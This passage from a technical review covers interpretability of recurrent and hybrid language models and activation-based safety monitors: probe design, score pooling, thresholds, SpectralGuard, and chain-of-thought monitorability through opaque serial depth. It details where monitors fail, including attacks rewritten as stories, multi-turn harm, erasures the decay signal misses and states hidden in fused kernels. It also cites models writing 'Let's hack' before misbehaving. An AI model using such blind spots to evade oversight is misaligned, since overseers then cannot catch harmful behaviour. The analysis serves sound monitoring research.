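Suppose the gates at the two tokens after the addition are 0.9 and 0.5, the dot product of the query and key is 0.8, and the dot product of the value and a token's output embedding is 2. That token's logit then rises by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.72, which roughly doubles its odds against a token whose logit stays the same.

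The formula ignores the erasing step of Gated DeltaNet, which has little effect only when later keys barely overlap w_i. It also assumes that the value passes directly to the output, although all the layers above can change it.

The formula matched the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Young says in the main text that this involves no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix he fitted G to the measurements by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and evaluated token. The fitted G also absorbs the effects of the higher layers. The R² of 0.98 is therefore poor evidence that the gates, the query and the embedding could have predicted the effect in advance. The fit also holds only for the most affected tokens, and R² drops to about 0.05 for the fiftieth most affected.

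In another test, closer to real prediction, Young used the formula to choose what to write to raise a given token's score, with one write in each of 2,000 trials. The score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the formula barely predicted the size of the change, with a correlation of 0.16 and an R² of −0.06.

### Steering with single writes

Young tried to influence whole replies by writing the chosen direction at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of the model's own write. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in all 300 of the 20-token continuations, compared with 33.3% without the edit. Those 300 trials cover 30 prompts and five positions, so they include only two different target tokens. Targets from three other groups, to which the model had initially assigned far lower probabilities, never appeared.

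In Qwen3.5-4B, amplifying WriteSAE atoms that are active at sentence boundaries also changed the model's style, reducing line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar intervention on atoms for proper nouns in another layer did not change how often the model capitalised words.

Paulo and colleagues steered the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV-v5 in 2024, and RWKV-v5's state is already a matrix. Young later described his edits as, to his knowledge, the first reported steering at the level of the cache (his term for the recurrent state) in a state space or hybrid layer, which is wrong as worded. His method does add finer control, because he changes individual writes and uses a formula to choose them.

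### Failures in other models and across training runs

The same method failed on several other models. On a head of Qwen3.5-4B, dictionary atoms beat deletion in 48% of 600 cases, which is chance level, even though the dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model. On RWKV-7, atoms beat deletion in 45.3% of cases.

WriteSAE also failed on DeltaNet. Its best atoms pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the model's writes, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young attributes this to DeltaNet's lack of overall decay, which lets old writes accumulate in the state, so the atoms learn their average direction. WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the state, and an atom can do this well without being a good substitute for the write at a particular token. Young suggests training on the writes more directly.

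In Mamba-2, the replacement test succeeded but steering failed. The logit formula had a negative R², and 3,600 attempts to edit generated text did not increase the target tokens. Young attributes Mamba-2's weaker match between atoms and writes to its update, which he describes as diagonal. But in Dao and Gu's formulation, Mamba-2 also writes one key-value pair per token, so the shape of the write can't be the whole reason.

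The atoms also depend on the random seed. When Young retrained WriteSAE on the same head with another seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared, counting a cosine similarity above 0.9 as a match. SAEs on transformers have this problem too, although the published figures are less extreme. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs on a layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30% of their features. They also found that TopK SAEs, the kind Young used, vary more between seeds than SAEs with a penalty on total activation.

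A low recurrence rate doesn't necessarily mean that the atoms are noise, because two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAE features that change from seed to seed still fall within subspaces that recur. Young compared individual atoms and the sizes of broad classes, but not subspaces. The class sizes stayed fairly stable. Unless the subspaces turn out to be stable too, anyone who monitors a model through particular atoms will have to identify those atoms again each time the dictionary is retrained.

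## Recurrent networks with nonlinear state updates

Unrolling and Young's formula for the effect of a write work only when state updates are linear. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit) have nonlinear updates, but tools from the study of dynamical systems still apply to them. Researchers have combined these tools with probes and interventions to explain several small networks in unusual detail.

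### Gates that depend on the state

A GRU updates its state like this:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ u_t

The GRU update looks like the simplest form of Mamba's update, with z_t as the gate and u_t as the new content. In Mamba, the gate depends only on the layer's input. In a GRU, z_t and u_t also depend on the old state, so how much information about token 1 remains after the model processes token 2 depends on what the state already contained. An LSTM has the same property, with separate gates for forgetting, writing and reading.

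The closest equivalent of a keep factor is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the old state on the new one. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) points out that for a linear model, the Jacobian is just the matrix A_t. For a nonlinear network, the Jacobian varies with the state, and it predicts the effects of only small changes accurately.

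A nonlinear update can let a network store one bit in a single number and repair small errors in it. For example, let the update be h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t), and let the input be zero. If the state starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.96. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but any small disturbance roughly doubles at the next step. A linear update can't do this with a single number, because the state fades to zero, grows without limit or stays wherever the last input left it.

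### Fixed-point analysis

The values 0, 0.96 and −0.96 are fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a way to find them in networks with hundreds of units. For a network that works token by token, with update F, the method goes as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its task and save many of its states.
2. Start from each saved state, hold the input constant (usually at zero) and use gradient descent to minimise q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|², which measures how far one update moves the state.
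3. Keep the states where q is zero, and also those where it is very small. The latter are slow points, which the network leaves so gradually that they can serve as memory for the length of a task.
4. Compute the Jacobian J at each of these points. Close to the point, a small deviation δ follows the linear rule δ_t ≈ J δ_(t-1).
5. Find the eigenvectors of J, the directions along which J only stretches or shrinks a deviation. The eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so at each step.

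A deviation in that direction shrinks with each token if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. The time constant τ = 1/|ln |λ|| is the number of tokens it takes the deviation to shrink or grow by a factor of e, which is about 9.5 for λ = 0.9 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

Step 2 finds saddles as well as stable points. Saddles attract the state from most directions but repel it along a few, so running the network until it settles would miss them. Sussillo and Barak showed why saddles matter with a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep outputting the latest pulse on each. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. When Sussillo and Barak raised the strength of one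 pulse in small steps, the network's path moved closer to a saddle until it crossed over to the other memory. The saddle thus marks how strong an input must be to change the stored memory.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative, and analyzed an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in detail.

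"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" reports about 500 approximate fixed points, lying along a single curve, in a network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The curve acts as a line attractor, meaning that the state drifts back if it is pushed off the line but stays where it is if it is moved along it. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The network's classification depends on the state's position along the line. The time constant in that direction is around 1,000 tokens, far longer than the average review of about 175 words. The next two directions have time constants of about 100 tokens, and activity in the rest decays faster. In nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, the network kept a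 running count of positive and negative words.

Near a fixed point, something like the unrolled weights returns. If J_in is the effect of an input on the state, a word x that appears k tokens before the end contributes

J^k J_in x

to the final state. This is the formula for a linear recurrence with the same keep matrix at every token. It is a good approximation for one step, with an error of about 10%. Over a whole review the errors add up, and an LSTM that ran on these approximations classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The analysis therefore explains how the network remembers, but it doesn't give weights that an investigator could rely on to trace a particular verdict.

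The task also required little more than counting. On film reviews from IMDB, a classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5%, more than any of the four networks. On Yelp reviews, the GRU scored 95.8% and the classifier 93.4%, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gap came from phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed up by training a GRU on an artificial task in which "extremely" affects only the next word and "not" affects the next four. The network again had a line attractor, along with short-lived activity in directions associated with the two words.

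Researchers still use the method. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line generalises to more categories. With three categories, the fixed points form a triangle, and with N, they form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. The method's use for language models is less certain, because they have to keep track of far more than a few running totals and receive a new token at every step, so their state may never settle near a fixed point.

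### Units that track grammatical number

Other early work looked at individual units. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) found single LSTM cells that counted the characters in a line or switched on inside quotation marks. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) also traced how several units work together.

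Their model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. They tested whether it preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. They set one unit at a time to zero and found two that mattered far more than the rest. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences of this kind fell from 92% to 48%. Without unit 988, accuracy on the reverse case ("The boy near the cars") fell from 87% to 54%. Neither unit was necessary when the verb followed the subject closely, because other units also track the number of the most recent noun.

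To keep the subject's number, a unit has to ignore the noun in between. An LSTM cell updates its content C as

C_t = f_t C_(t-1) + i_t C̃_t

where f_t is the forget gate, i_t is the input gate and C̃_t is the new content. With f_t = 1 and i_t = 0, the content stays the same. A third unit, 1150, helps to bring this about. It is active from the subject to the verb, and its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

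This circuit needs gates that depend on the state, since the state of unit 1150 controls what the other two units keep. The scan of a single Mamba layer couldn't implement it, because the layer's step size doesn't depend on the state. Two Mamba layers could still do something similar if the lower one tracked the syntax and set the gates of the upper one.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Most interpretability tools look for features as directions in a model's activations. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature is represented this way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) presents a counterexample.

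Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six sizes to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest network repeated 95% of sequences without error, and all but the two smallest repeated essentially all of them. The researchers then looked for where the state stores each symbol. They first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions in the state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence. If the guess was right, the network should output the original sequence with only the symbols at those positions changed. Their second guess was that the directions store pairs of neighbouring symbols.

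Both guesses failed for the smallest networks, as the first two rows of this table show. The figures are percentages of successful interventions.

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitudes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The gates suggested another explanation. In a large network, different channels close sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own part of the state. In a small one, all the channels close gradually together, so each symbol enters more weakly than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. In their toy version of it, each symbol has one direction e, and its strength falls by a factor of 0.4 at each position. The sequence b, d, a becomes

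h = e_b + 0.4 e_d + 0.16 e_a

The strongest direction gives the first output, b. The network then receives b as its next input and subtracts e_b, which leaves d as the strongest, and the process repeats. Later symbols can't outweigh an earlier one, because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and all further terms add up to only about 0.67.

The same direction e_d represents d in every position here, and only its strength shows the position, so no direction stands for "d in second place". Changing the second symbol from d to c requires adding 0.4 (e_c − e_d). The successful intervention in the table does this with directions and strengths learned for each network.

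This intervention's success isn't conclusive by itself, because it also works on the large networks, which do have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned strengths can imitate any set of gates that close in order. The evidence that the small networks use magnitudes is this success together with the failure of the other two interventions and the results from probes. On the 64-unit network, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a small nonlinear network recovered 4%, and a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%.

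Peeling the onion requires the network to receive each output back as input, as language models also do. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without this feedback, the networks learned directions for pairs, and the intervention on pairs succeeded in 95% of cases. A lack of room therefore doesn't fully explain the onion, although separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would take 270 directions and the networks have only 64 units.

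The result refutes the strong hypothesis for tiny networks on one artificial task. The onion representation works when the network has to reproduce a sequence in order, but it doesn't let the network retrieve an arbitrary item, and the larger networks solved the task without it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers and state space models could also learn it, but they didn't test this. The toy version only adds scaled vectors to its memory, so the representation doesn't seem to require a nonlinear update.

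When a monitoring probe finds nothing, the state may still hold the information almost perfectly, but in a kind of code the probe was not designed to detect. An SAE might well find the direction for d in such a network, but a researcher would probably interpret its strength as confidence and miss that it encodes the order.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban well without any built-in model of the game. A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The DRC has three LSTM layers whose states are grids with one cell per square of the board. It runs all three layers three times before each move, so it is recurrent over both time and depth. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggested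 that it was planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the network's state at each square to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board alone. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

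To test whether these plans affect the player's behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this at the last layer made the player take the long route and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% with random vectors of similar length. For routes along which the player pushes a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

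In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the network's state along the probe's vectors redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases, and in 82.5% when any of the alternative directions counted as a success. The probe for the player's own direction also predicted well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72%, but changing the state in the same way worked in only 7.1% of cases.

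The researchers also found that the decoded plan became longer and more accurate during thinking steps, in which the network sees the first position repeatedly without moving. Six of these steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the team's later paper reports the same gain for ten steps. The levels that the network solved only with the extra time were mostly ones where it would otherwise have pushed its first box about four steps too early.

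The network had also learned to gain extra time for planning. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments (0.96 versus 0.60 F1 points per step), and forcing six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. A monitor with access only to the moves could easily have missed the purpose of these circles.

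A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explained much of the mechanism. It found that no probe is needed, because individual channels of the state represent movement in one direction. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold the plan. When the researchers stopped these from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Changing the channels that represent the player's movement redirected the player in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probe had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

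The network's weights show how it builds a route:

- Some weights start a route next to each box and target.
- Others extend it by a square at a time in the same direction, or turn it when the way ahead is blocked.
- Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

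The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying its route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

Whether this amounts to search is disputed. In 2024 the team reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and then choose the one with the highest value. In 2025 it concluded that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, with activations that work somewhat like estimates of value. The competition between routes supports the second view. But the winning route is generally the one that connects to its target first, and the activations don't reflect the drawback of a longer path, so the network's evaluation of its plans is rudimentary at best.

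These networks provide the best evidence so far that researchers can find and change a plan inside a nonlinear recurrent state. The task made this easier because the state has the same layout as the board, and a plan can be drawn as a set of arrows on the board. A language model's state has no such layout, and its plans may not break down into a few standard moves.

### Nonlinear layers in large language models

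Nonlinear recurrence disappeared from large language models because it was slow to train, but it can now be trained faster. Danieli and colleagues start with a guess for the states at all tokens, replace each state update with its linear approximation, solve the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, and use the solution as the next guess. Three rounds were enough in their experiments. They trained adapted LSTMs and GRUs with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size.

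Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *M²RNN* that the method is fast enough to be practical only because Danieli and colleagues restrict how units within a layer can influence one another, which makes the layer considerably less expressive. With this restriction, a circuit like the one for grammatical number, in which one unit sets the gates of two others, would have to span several layers.

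Mishra and colleagues use slow nonlinear layers, but only a few of them. Like Gated DeltaNet, their layer has a matrix as its state, but its update is nonlinear. In a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters, replacing a single recurrent layer with one of theirs gave most of the benefit of replacing every recurrent layer, and slowed training only slightly. *xLSTM* (2024) also mixes two kinds of layer. One keeps the connections from the old state to the gates, and the other drops them so that it can run in parallel.

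There seems to be no interpretability study of xLSTM yet, and the work on the other two designs concerns speed and accuracy. Probes and lenses on the residual stream should carry over, but exact unrolling would fail if even one layer were nonlinear. The training method of Danieli and colleagues could provide a partial substitute, because it already computes a Jacobian at every token. Multiplying these Jacobians would give approximate weights between tokens, although errors in such approximations can build up quickly, as in the sentiment networks.

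## Monitors that read activations in deployed models

Most of the probes described so far ran on small sets of test prompts. A monitor in a deployed product has to score every exchange as it happens, using little compute and raising very few false alarms. Two developers published accounts of such monitors in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

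### From activations to a score

These monitors need little extra compute because the model already computes the activations, and the probe only multiplies them by learned weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a large open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Kramár and colleagues read the residual stream at one layer, halfway through the model, and only for the user's input. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one long vector and keep scoring while the model writes its reply. In their tests, using fewer layers let more attacks through.

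Scoring a reply as it is generated complicates training, because the label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, which may begin with a harmless paragraph. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give such openings a probability of about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by the exponential of its score, so tokens with low scores add little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

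### Combining scores over a long exchange

The monitor has to turn the scores for individual tokens into one verdict. A plain average fails on long texts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and the other 990 tokens score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5, however long the text is.

But taking the highest value gives a long harmless text more chances to set off the alarm. If each window of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, a text of 900,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues measured both kinds of error on very long prompts, with the harmless ones averaging over 900,000 tokens:

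| How the monitor combines scores | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned attention weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token for each probe head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned attention weights, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
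| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, without a probe | 6.1% | 0.7% |

They selected the ten-token version for further tests. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Anthropic's system uses a running average:

s_t = α z_t + (1 − α) s_(t-1)

Here z_t is the probe's score for token t. The formula is itself a linear recurrence whose state is one number and whose keep factor is fixed at 1 − α. The 13.6% false-alarm rate in the table doesn't necessarily apply to it, because Kramár and colleagues trained the probe behind that figure on plain averages, whereas Cunningham and colleagues smoothed the scores over 16 tokens during training. Cunningham and colleagues also cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how well the system works on exchanges of a million tokens.

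The monitor can also compute an attention-weighted average without a growing cache. It keeps running sums of the weighted scores and of the weights, and divides the first by the second.

### Thresholds, escalation and cost

To get a given false-alarm rate, a developer runs the monitor on harmless exchanges and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share score above it. With 10,000 exchanges and a target of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used this target in their tests, on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

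In both systems, a suspicious score usually leads to a further check. Anthropic's probe passes the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high. In December 2025, Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

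The system used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation of classifiers. The refusal rate also fell from 0.073% to 0.05%, although an intermediate version without a probe had a rate of only 0.036%. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and send the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The share of cases that the most accurate version sends to Flash is unclear, because the main text gives 8% and an appendix gives about 3%. When used alone, the selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of plain short attacks. Of the attacks that another model had rewritten as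 stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

### The reading site and pooling in a hybrid model

Neither developer reports a test on a model that it identifies as recurrent or hybrid, so any prediction of what would change on such a model has to rely on smaller experiments and on how the layers work.

Recurrent and state space models still have a residual stream, so a probe can attach to it without modification. But experiments suggest that the layer must be chosen more carefully. In Hoang and colleagues' retrieval tests, the best layers for a probe on Mamba-2 were in the first quarter of the model, so a probe placed halfway up would have missed them. In Zamba2, a harm detector worked at the attention layers but failed at the Mamba layers. A probe that reads all layers should be safer, since training can give unreliable layers little weight, but this is an inference.

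*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) uses a recurrent model's activations to screen documents for strings that damage a recurrent model's memory. It runs a separate Mamba model on each document and classifies every token from the outputs of Mamba's blocks, not from its recurrent state. The F1 score was 99.3% on familiar strings and 82% on the least familiar group. The paper tests only résumés. Because CLASP never reads the protected model's activations, it can guard a model of any architecture, but it can't detect anything that only the protected model computes.

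The formulas for pooling scores contain nothing specific to transformers, so they should carry over, though this is again an inference. However, in Hoang and colleagues' tests, the ability of a probe at the last token to detect earlier text declined faster in Mamba than in transformers. A monitor that scores each token as it arrives and stores the highest score avoids this problem, because the score remains even if the model's state no longer holds the request.

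This doesn't help when harm builds up over several turns and no single passage looks dangerous. A probe can then detect the harm only if the model itself connects the turns. Even on Gemini, the selected probe missed 26% of such attacks. A hybrid's recurrent state can also carry a persona that becomes visible only in the reply, so monitoring the reply as well as the input is probably more important for a hybrid.

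### Storing and reaching the recurrent state

A monitor could also read the recurrent state directly. In the larger Mamba-2 that Yarden and colleagues probed, the state has about a million numbers per layer. A linear probe would need about 2 million operations per token to read that many, which is still negligible next to the compute needed for a separate classifier.

Storage is the bigger problem, at least during training. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk so that developers can try many probe designs without running the model again. They trained on 3,175 prompts. If each prompt had 1,000 tokens and each number were stored in 16 bits, one layer's residual stream would take up 26 gigabytes, and one layer's recurrent state would take up 6.7 terabytes.

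Saving the state only at the end of each prompt would reduce this to 6.7 gigabytes, but early content may have faded by then. A more compact probe could imitate the way the layer reads its own state, with the score

score = aᵀ S b

for each head's state S. With heads of 64 by 128 numbers, the vectors a and b have 192 weights between them, compared with 8,192 for an unrestricted linear probe. These figures are arithmetic, and whether such a probe would detect anything useful is a separate question.

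The state is also hard to access. Gu and Dao's fast implementation of Mamba uses a fused kernel, a single GPU program that combines several steps. While processing a prompt, the kernel keeps the intermediate states in the chip's small, fast memory and writes only the layer's outputs to main memory. A monitor therefore can't read those states, and an implementation that saves them loses much of the speed.

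A monitor could still read some states. When the model generates text, it has to save its state after every token. Mamba-2 processes a prompt in chunks and passes a state from one chunk to the next, so a modified kernel could save those states too. These claims are based on the design of the algorithms rather than on a test of a monitor.

Fast attention kernels also don't expose their intermediate results. The documentation of TransformerLens' *supported_architectures* package describes forcing one model to use a slower form of attention so that researchers can record its attention outputs. Production probes have avoided this slowdown because they read the output of whole layers, which every implementation has to produce.

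Research libraries are adding support for recurrent models. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing activations, wraps existing model code instead of rewriting it and supports 48 architectures, including Mamba. Phylliida's *Mamba Lens* is a separate version for Mamba in which the fast GPU kernels are optional. The nnsight library gives access to the inputs and outputs of a model's modules. None of these libraries exposes a state inside a fused kernel, because they can record only what the underlying code makes available.

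### Retraining after an architecture change

A probe's weights fit only the model that supplied its training activations, so developers have to retrain it for each new model, even if both models are transformers. They can reuse the labelled exchanges because these are text. Harm probes transferred from another architecture can also help when labels are scarce.

Changing the architecture means choosing the layer, the pooling method and the threshold again. Experience with Gemini suggests these choices deserve more effort than repeated training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points. Choosing the best run by its validation score reduced the error by 0.008 on average, while switching from the simplest type of probe to the best reduced the typical error from 0.064 to 0.025.

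Barez and colleagues warn that monitors can fail silently when conditions change. A probe attached to the wrong layer may give low scores, just as it would for harmless traffic. The developer therefore needs to run known attacks through the whole system after each model change, including the fast kernels used in production.

### Step size and decay as warning signals

Recurrent models also provide signals that transformers lack, such as the step size, from which a probe could detect harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, proposes monitoring how fast the state fades. For Mamba, the measure is the largest keep factor in a layer:

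ρ_t = max_i exp(Δ_t a_i)

Here the a_i are the negative numbers on the diagonal of A. After ten tokens, the slowest-fading part of the state retains 82% of its content if ρ stays at 0.98, but only 0.0006% if ρ stays at 0.3.

SpectralGuard computes this value in all 24 layers of a Mamba with 130 million parameters and passes a summary of each layer to a simple classifier. It caught 245 of 250 adversarial prompts and raised 15 false alarms on 250 harmless ones. It slowed the model by about 15%. A version that used only one layer had a false-alarm rate of 67%. On the hybrid Zamba2, the F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.96 on Mamba. Bonetto had to set a new threshold for Zamba2 because the average on harmless prompts was 0.29 instead of about 0.9.

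The 6% false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic refusals, though it is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates. A more serious problem is that the classifier may have learned to recognise scrambled text, since Bonetto describes the adversarial prompts in the Mamba tests as text with its words shuffled. In the single-layer test, the average ρ was 0.9090 for shuffled prompts and 0.9086 for harmless ones, so that layer's state did not fade any faster on the shuffled prompts.

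Ordinary formatting could also disturb the measure, because Mamba's step size is unusually large at newlines and other boundaries. In Gated DeltaNet, the measure would miss some erasures. If the current key has length 1, the layer multiplies the content stored under that key by α_t (1 − β_t) and everything else by α_t, so its largest keep factor is α_t whatever the value of β_t. The model could therefore erase one stored item completely without changing ρ. To detect that, a monitor would also have to record β_t and the key.

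## How much reasoning each kind of recurrence can leave unwritten

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer and flags anything suspicious. It doesn't need the model's activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before they misbehaved. How much such a monitor can help depends on how much of its reasoning a model has to write down, and recurrence can change that.

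### Why a transformer has to think in text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may do so out of habit, which it could lose in further training or override if it learned that someone was reading. Or it may need to write in order to complete the task.

A transformer has to write out long chains of reasoning because information in it moves only up the layers and forward along the text. When it computes layer 10 at the current token, attention can read what layer 9 produced at all earlier tokens, but not what layer 11 produced there. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of steps can therefore be at most 60 long, however long the text is. To work further on a result from the top layer, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom, which gives it another 60 steps.

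Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. They expect people to be able to read it by default because the model learned to write from human text. They acknowledge that a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning or give words private meanings, and that some harmful acts need little reasoning. They also warn that models that reason in hidden vectors might not need to write down any of their thoughts.

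### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers works for ordinary transformers, but it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from complexity theory. It treats the model as a circuit of operations that each take at most two numbers, and marks the points a person can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a readable point.

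Operations that run in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model, and it limits the circuit's size because a huge lookup table could otherwise replace any model.

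Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so the published depths are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B by hand. Their automatic calculator gives results about 28% higher. From its results, they suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are shallower than dense models. Later figures from the same calculator don't support this as a general rule. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B.

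The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a test that a developer can apply before training. A point counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, which can include code or images as well as text.
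- The set of possible outputs has not grown beyond what pretraining gave a meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat these outputs as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

Training also must not send gradients back through the point, because that could turn a word into an arbitrary code for the layers that read it. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it, even if the model's written reasoning turns into gibberish. A model with low NLS depth therefore has to pass long reasoning through tokens, but people may not be able to follow that reasoning.

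For a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of width d and a text of S tokens, the formula is approximately

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

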